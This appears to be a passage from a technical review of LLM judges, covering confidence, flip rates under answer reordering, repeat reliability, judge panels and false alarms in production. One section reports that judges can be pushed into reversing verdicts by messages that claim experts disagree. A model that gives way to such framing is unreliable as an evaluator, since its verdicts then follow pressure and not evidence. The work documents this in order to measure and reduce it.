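A shift of five points can overturn a verdict at 0.55, but overturning one at 0.9 takes a shift of 40. Reversing the order moved Jev's confidence by 4.5 points on average, so it rarely overturned a confident verdict. A framing that caused larger shifts could overturn confident verdicts.

Li and colleagues also gave Jev 100 prompts with four candidate answers each, rotating the candidates so that each appeared once in every position. Jev's choice changed on 13 prompts, all with an average confidence below 0.56. Averaging probabilities can lower confidence when the choices disagree, but Jev's confidence was also below 0.6 in each individual presentation where its choice differed from its averaged choice.

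### Two ways to count confident flips

The same reversal test gave less reassuring results for other judges, which wrote their probabilities as numbers. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, 131 of 187 flips occurred at a confidence of 0.9 or above, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40 of 77 did. Li and colleagues conclude that some judges change their verdicts while confident.

However, most of these judges' verdicts have a confidence above 0.9. Dividing the number of flips by the number of verdicts in each group gives a different result.

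| Judge | Share of verdicts at 0.9 or above | Flip rate among these | Flip rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70% | 0.2% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 6% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 6% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90% | 8% | 29% |

Confident verdicts were much more stable for every judge in the table. Sending verdicts with confidence below 0.9 to a person would remove 97% of Jev's flips but only 30% of Qwen's, because just a tenth of Qwen's verdicts fall below that threshold. A higher threshold might remove more of Qwen's flips, if its confidence varies enough above 0.9.

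A stable verdict can still be wrong, and some irrelevant features affect Jev's confident verdicts. The RM-Bench benchmark presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Among pairs that Jev judged with at least 0.9 confidence, it was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was, even though its rubric ruled out preferring an answer for its length or confident style. Rewriting an answer may change small details of its meaning, and style is part of the item rather than framing, but the result shows that presentation can produce confident errors.

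*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that on five criteria where Jev's confidence did not distinguish its errors from its correct ratings, its ratings were too low by an average of 0.58 to 1.38 levels. If a judge is consistently too strict, its confidence may not be any lower on the verdicts it gets wrong.

### Judges that change their minds when challenged

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested a stronger influence on older judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, each judged which answer was better in 100 pairs and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Repeating the exact prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

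The researchers then challenged each verdict with a message that expressed doubt, claimed that experts disagreed or argued for the answer the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the message cited experts. On the 86 pairs that people had labelled, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human preference, mainly because most of the original verdicts had matched it. The judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched the human preference and 54% of those that did not.

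This design cannot distinguish a judge that follows the challenger's preference from one that switches whenever someone questions it. In a second version, the researchers therefore chose the favoured answer *t* independently of the judge's verdict. The flip rate fell to 19.4%, or 31.7% when the message cited experts. They measured steering by comparing verdicts after the challenge with verdicts after neutral reconsideration:

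$$\mathrm{DS} = \Pr(\text{verdict after challenge} = t) - \Pr(\text{verdict after neutral request} = t).$$

The result was −0.018, so the challenges did not move verdicts towards the favoured answer overall. If neutral reconsideration again changed nothing, these figures imply that the judges reversed about 18% of the verdicts the message opposed and 21% of those it supported. They seem to have treated any challenge as a sign of a mistake, even when it supported their verdict.

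Challenges to the judge's choice reversed 49% of verdicts in the first version but only about 18% in the second. Choosing the target independently explains why the overall rate fell, but not why opposing messages became less effective. The wording or setup may also have differed, so 49% is not a reliable estimate of how often an ordinary objection would change a verdict.

### What the stated confidence could show

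All confidence scores in this study were between 70 and 100, with an average of 89 before the challenge. Dutta and Moharir conclude that developers cannot use confidence to filter out unreliable verdicts. Their results show that high confidence did not prevent reversals, but they don't report flip rates separately for different confidence levels, so confidence could still be informative. It would be if, for example, 70% of verdicts with a confidence of 75 flipped, compared with 30% of those at 95.

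Disagreement between the two judges, another sign of doubt, did predict reversals. The judges reversed 75% of their verdicts on the 17 pairs where they had originally disagreed, compared with 43% on the 83 pairs where they had agreed. This suggests that doubtful verdicts are easier to overturn even under social pressure. But excluding those 17 pairs would remove only about a quarter of the reversals.

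The comparison so far uses the judge's confidence before the framing changed. But a developer whose prompt already contains an expert's opinion sees only the confidence the judge gives with that opinion in the prompt. Among verdicts that reversed after a message citing experts, 95% came with lower confidence than before. In the reviewer's-note experiment, one judge moved from a pass at 99% confidence to a fail at 70%, which a threshold of 90% would have caught. A threshold might therefore catch many reversed verdicts, but it could also reject many correct ones whose confidence had fallen. Dutta and Moharir don't report enough data to compare the two groups.

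### Why the two studies may disagree

Jev's confidence comes from probabilities that TypeSafe trained against outcomes, while GPT-4o stated a number. But GPT-6 also states its confidence, and none of its 23 flips in the order test occurred at 0.9 or above. So stated confidence can also identify stable verdicts, though training probabilities directly may help.

Whether confident verdicts are stable probably depends on the type of framing. Swapping two answers gives no hint about which is better, so it mostly changes verdicts that were already close. A message that experts disagree with the verdict gives the judge a reason to change it. Even a confident judge should defer to experts it considers more reliable than itself, and its initial confidence in its verdict doesn't measure how much it trusts them. Nobody has shown that Jev's confident verdicts would stay the same after such a message.

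Newer models may also be harder to sway, but the order test shows no simple trend. 80 of GPT-4.1's 208 flips came at a confidence of 0.9 or above, while none of GPT-6's did, which suggests progress. But GPT-5.4 had 28 of its 87 flips at that confidence, compared with 10 of 76 for the older GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 also flipped while confident.

Finally, a relation between confidence and stability is hard to find when confidence hardly varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported confidence below 0.9 for only 8% of its verdicts. With 1,848 usable pairs, that was 147 verdicts, enough to show that they flipped about ten times as often as the rest. In a study with 200 verdicts, the same share would be only 16. The relation is even harder to find if the judge uses only a few round numbers, such as 85, 90 and 95.

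### An experiment that would decide

The two studies differ in judges, items, confidence and framing all at once. A better test would give every judge the same items and vary the other factors separately. It could use about 1,500 pairs with objectively correct answers, including enough easy and difficult ones to make confidence vary. The judges should include Jev, GPT-4o, a recent reasoning model and an open model whose activations the researchers can read.

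Each judge would assess every pair ten times with the original prompt. These runs would provide the repeat flip rate and the agreement among samples. The researchers would also record the judge's stated confidence and, where available, its token probabilities and the output of a linear probe. Jev would supply its trained probabilities. The judge would then assess the same pairs under five changes:

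- the two answers in reverse order
- a paraphrased rubric
- an irrelevant sentence of about the same length as the expert's objection
- a neutral request to reconsider
- an objection from a claimed expert, in favour of an answer that the researchers choose by coin toss

Jev cannot hold a conversation, so it would have to receive the objection as a note in its input. The other judges should receive it both as a note and as a follow-up message. Otherwise, a difference between Jev and the rest might come from how the objection was delivered.

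For each kind of confidence, the researchers would sort the verdicts into bands of equal size. Equal bands are better than a fixed cutoff because a confidence of 0.9 is high for some judges and typical for others. For each change, they would then subtract the repeat flip rate from the flip rate in each band.

Researchers should record the model's confidence after each change in framing, and report how many reversed and unreversed verdicts a confidence threshold would then reject. Reference labels would show how many of the accepted verdicts had gone from right to wrong.

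If the corrected flip rate is close to zero in the most confident bands for all five changes, a confidence threshold protects against framing as well as ordinary doubt. If the expert's objection is the only exception, the threshold protects against accidental changes to the prompt, but the developer still has to keep other people's verdicts out of it. If the result depends on how the researchers measured confidence, even with the same judge and objection, the developer should choose the measure that best predicts which verdicts will hold.

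Distinguishing a flip rate of 1% from one of 3% requires roughly 800 confident verdicts under each prompt. For most judges, 1,500 pairs should provide that many. The 22,500 basic calls would cost about $270 at the price Li and colleagues measured for GPT-6, about $12 per 1,000 judgments. Longer answers and follow-up conversations would raise the cost somewhat.

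## What agreement and disagreement between judgments can show

That experiment would need reference labels as well as repeated runs, because comparing a judge's verdicts with one another reveals only some of its errors. Writing a score as a sum shows which errors these comparisons can reveal.

### The parts of a score

Suppose a judge gives an answer a score *s* from 1 to 10. The score has four parts:

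$$s = r + b + f + e,$$

where *r* is the reference value, *b* the shared bias, *f* the framing effect and *e* a random error that changes from run to run and averages zero. The shared bias is whatever error remains in all the judgments a tester compares. If the tester uses the same rubric in both the original and the fresh context, for example, any error that the rubric causes is part of *b*.

Say the reference value is 8, the shared bias −2 and the framing effect −1, and the random error has a standard deviation of 1. If the tester runs the framed prompt 25 times, the standard deviation of the average is only 1/√25, or 0.2. The framed mean will be near 5 (8 − 2 − 1), and the mean of 25 runs in a fresh context will be near 6 (8 − 2). Subtracting one from the other leaves

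$$(r + b + f) - (r + b) = f,$$

so the tester learns that the framing lowered the score by about one point. The reference value and the shared bias cancel out. The fresh mean is still two points too low, and nothing in the 50 scores reveals this. With 2,500 runs of each prompt, the means would be even closer to 5 and 6, but no closer to 8.

The same scores would also fit other combinations:

| Reference value | Shared bias | Framing effect | Framed mean | Fresh mean |
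|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | 5 | 6 |

The fresh mean is right in the second row, but the framed mean is right in the third because the framing happens to cancel the bias. The tester can't determine which row applies without a reference label.

This sum simplifies real judges, whose bias and framing effects can both vary from item to item, but repetition has the same limit for them. In tests by Yagubyan, an average of 13.6% of repeated runs of the same comparison went against the judge's majority verdict. Eleven repeats were enough to match the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time, but that majority is only the judge's usual verdict and may be wrong. Apollo Research similarly found that averaging several runs of one model barely reduced its error in most cases.

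### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

The order of two answers can change a judge's verdict, and repeating the same prompt can't reveal this framing effect. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero. For 17 of the judges, they measured repeat reliability, or how closely verdicts match across three to five identical runs (1 is a perfect match). They also counted how many verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped.

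| Judge | Benchmark | Repeat reliability | Verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 0.992 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 0.988 | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | JudgeBench | 0.915 | 21.9% |

Qwen3-8B had the highest repeat reliability of any judge on MT-Bench, but it also changed the most verdicts after a swap. Random variation can't explain those changes, because the model's individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time.

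Norman and colleagues also report position bias, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the answer in position A wins. It was 0.192 for Qwen3-8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If there were no ties, one position won 69% of Qwen3-8B's comparisons. But when a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so a flip rate of 18.9% could raise one position's share to at most about 59%. Ties or a different way of counting may explain the gap. The flip rates still show that both judges sometimes chose an answer because of its position.

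By a rough estimate, swapping the order of the answers would have revealed about half of Qwen3-8B's errors on JudgeBench. Each of the 350 pairs has one correct answer, so if the verdict changes, the judge was wrong in one of the two orders. This happened on about 128 pairs, which accounts for 128 wrong verdicts out of 700. The model's accuracy in a separate test was 64.5%. If that accuracy holds for both orders, about 250 of the 700 verdicts were wrong. The remaining 120 or so would come from about 60 pairs on which the judge chose the wrong answer both times, which swapping doesn't reveal.

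Agreement between a judge's verdicts on a checklist can also be misleading. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. A common statistic for the consistency of test items was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, so it mostly measures the set of answers rather than the judge.

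### Agreement among several judges

Using different prompts and models can remove errors that repetition can't, as long as the judges don't share those errors. Kishore (2026) demonstrated this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated scores for requests written by language learners. In the simulation, three models scored each request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

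Kishore then estimated how reliably a score would rank the requests if differences between models and wordings also counted as error. If *σ²<sub>p</sub>* is the variance between requests and *σ²<sub>δ</sub>* is the variance from everything that changes their ranking by mistake, the reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta}.$$

It was 0.74 for a single score. Five runs raised it to only 0.78, and the published variances imply that even unlimited runs would raise it no higher than 0.80. Four calls divided between two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

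Kishore had also given all three simulated models a preference for longer requests. Using more models and wordings did not reveal it. The preference made the scores look more reliable, because it counted as a real difference between requests. The models' average scores also correlated closely with the human scores (0.88). The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the model and human scores for each request with the request's length. A developer who has human labels can therefore still miss a bias by looking only at overall agreement.

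The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score one another's answers to the MT-Bench questions. With five scores per question from one randomly chosen judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time. Rotating through all five judges, with the same number of calls, reduced this to 20%. But the panel's average was the standard of comparison, so a bias shared by all five judges would count as correct.

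Shared errors can also make a large panel much less informative than it looks. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even a unanimous panel can therefore be wrong fairly often.

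### The four cases

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) presents a method for checking several judges without using labels. Like the consistency checks for one judge, it relies on the fact that disagreement proves at least one judgment is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right.

In the earlier invented example, a judge assessed 200 summaries in their original conversations and again in fresh contexts, and its verdicts differed on 36. Suppose that people then label all 200:

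| The two verdicts | Fresh verdict | Summaries | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | 140 | Both verdicts are right |
| Agree | Wrong | 24 | Both verdicts are wrong |
| Differ | Right | 22 | The original context or chance led to an error |
| Differ | Wrong | 14 | The fresh context or chance led to an error |

When both verdicts are right, the developer can conclude that removing the context did not change the verdict on that summary. But without labels, they can't tell that the verdict is right, because the 24 cases in the second row look the same. Here, 15% of the verdicts that agree are wrong. The developer could estimate that rate by labelling a sample of the cases where the verdicts agree.

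When models assess their own work, as in the earlier tests on code patches, it seems to be common for the original verdict to be wrong and the fresh one right. Replacing the original would then correct the error.

In the 14 cases in the last row, replacing the original verdict would introduce an error. The original conversation might have contained a useful fact, or its framing might have cancelled a bias, as in the third combination of scores above. Without labels, the developer can't distinguish these cases from the 22 in the row above.

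A difference between the two verdicts therefore justifies a human check, but not automatically using the fresh verdict. In this example, always using the fresh verdict would raise accuracy from 77% to 81%. If the last two counts were swapped, doing so would lower accuracy from 81% to 77%, although the flip rate would still be 18%. Having people decide all 36 disagreements would raise accuracy to 88% in both cases.

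Labels for just those 36 summaries would show which way of asking was more accurate on this set, because the two have the same number of errors on the rest. But with so few cases, a split of 22 to 14 could easily be due to chance. The developer also needs labels for some of the summaries where the verdicts agree to learn how accurate either way of asking is overall.

### When context is part of the question

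All four cases apply only if the judge answers the same question both times. The question changes if the fresh prompt leaves out an earlier message that the right verdict depends on.

In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) shows how much a final message can depend on earlier ones. In his example, a user asks for a travel laptop, adds a budget and a need for Linux support, rejects one model and finally asks, "Which is better?" Someone who read only that question wouldn't know what to compare or what matters to the user.

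Tannenbaum took 180 real conversations and had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last message of each three times: with the whole conversation, with no earlier turns, and with a summary of the earlier turns (up to 160 words). GPT-5.5 then read the full conversation and all three answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it met the user's request, and judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do. Differences in style or detail did not count.

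| What the model received | Answers materially different from those with the full conversation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | – | 3.80 |
| Last message only | 44.7% | 3.31 |
| Last message and summary | 30.8% | 3.78 |

The 95% interval for the 44.7% is 33.8% to 56.1%. Each answer came from a single run, so some of the differences would probably have appeared even with the same input. But random variation should affect both comparisons about equally, and the summary lowered the rate by 13.9 points (95% interval 4.9 to 24.1). So at least part of the effect comes from the missing context.

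The full conversation led to a better answer than the last message alone in 36.2% of cases and a worse one in 6.0%. However, a model did all the scoring, and the study tested answers to users, not verdicts. A judge's prompt usually includes the item and the rubric, so removing earlier turns should change verdicts less often than it changes answers.

### Testing that verdicts change when they should

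A judge that always answers PASS would do perfectly on these repeat and re-asking tests, with a flip rate of zero for identical prompts, reversed answers and fresh contexts. It would even be calibrated if 70% of the items deserved a pass and it always reported 70% confidence.

A developer therefore also needs a test in which the right verdict changes. For example, if the tester changes the vote in the bridge article to 11 to 0, the summary's claim of a unanimous vote becomes true, and the verdict should change from FAIL to PASS. Because the tester made the change, they know the right verdict without a separate label. Bagaria and colleagues' pairs of good and bad medical answers worked in much the same way.

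Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose a more general version. They gradually damage the evidence and check whether the judge's accuracy falls. They ran GPT-5-mini five times at each level of noise *n* and fitted a straight line to its accuracy *A*:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n + \varepsilon.$$

A task passes if *β*<sub>1</sub> is significantly below zero. The noise was typos and missing words for text, and random amounts added to the numbers for tables.

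Accuracy fell on all four text tasks, which involved classifying the sentiment of reviews and financial news. For tables, it fell on only 49 of 138 classification tasks. The researchers counted a task if accuracy fell with either of two kinds of noise, so chance alone could have produced about 13 of the 49. Accuracy fell with both kinds on only 32 tasks. Performance fell on 5 of the 21 tasks that required predicting a number.

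When a task fails this test, the model may be ignoring the evidence, or it may already be guessing, in which case noise can't lower its accuracy much. On data without noise, median accuracy was 0.62 for tasks that failed and 0.69 for tasks that passed, but the difference could be due to chance. The non-numeric columns, which the noise left unchanged, may also have contained enough information for the right answer. In this experiment, GPT-5-mini was classifying data, not grading another model's work.

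Measuring accuracy requires labels, so the test can't replace them. Despite its name, the test also doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because the researchers did not record confidence. A well-calibrated judge should become less confident as the evidence gets worse, and a developer could check this with the same procedure.

### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students, collected repeated judgments and also tested whether its judges still caught serious failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Analysts review the flagged responses to decide whether to change a product.

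Most of the failures the judges reported were false alarms. A second model reviewed 140,000 reported failures from production and did not confirm 94% of them. This disagreement alone could not show which model was right. But the team also used fixed rules and human review to check 4,002 reported failures on a set of 2,482 test responses, and only 24 (0.6%) were real.

The company made three changes:

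- Most judges now assess each response up to three, four or five times, and raise a flag only if every run returns a fail.
- Softer rubrics tell many of the judges to ignore debatable or isolated problems, or to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it for one item on a list.
- Each judge now uses whichever of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked best for its task, where previously all had used Sonnet 4.5.

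After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same test responses, and 43 of them (48.9%) were real. The two figures are not fully comparable, because people checked all 88 by hand. The team had also used these responses to choose the new settings, so precision may be lower on other responses.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from repeating judgments, because the company combined the changes differently for each judge and did not test every combination. In an early trial with three judges and unchanged rubrics, requiring three fails instead of one cut flags by about 40%, so most flags appeared in all three runs. The full set of changes cut flags by 98%. Five judges still run only once, including the one for reading level, whose flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero. Based on their records of the process, Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes mattered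 most.

Repetition can't explain the increase in real failures from 24 to 43, because requiring every run to fail can only remove flags that a single run of the same judge would have raised. The extra failures must come from the new models, the changes to the rubrics (which also became stricter about some priority failures), or the different method of checking.

To check whether the judges had become too lenient, the team tested them on 570 responses that each contained an obvious, serious failure. The judges caught all of them, so they were not passing everything. But a high score was likely, because the team had kept only cases that people and several model judges agreed were failures. The test doesn't show how many moderate failures the judges miss under the new settings.
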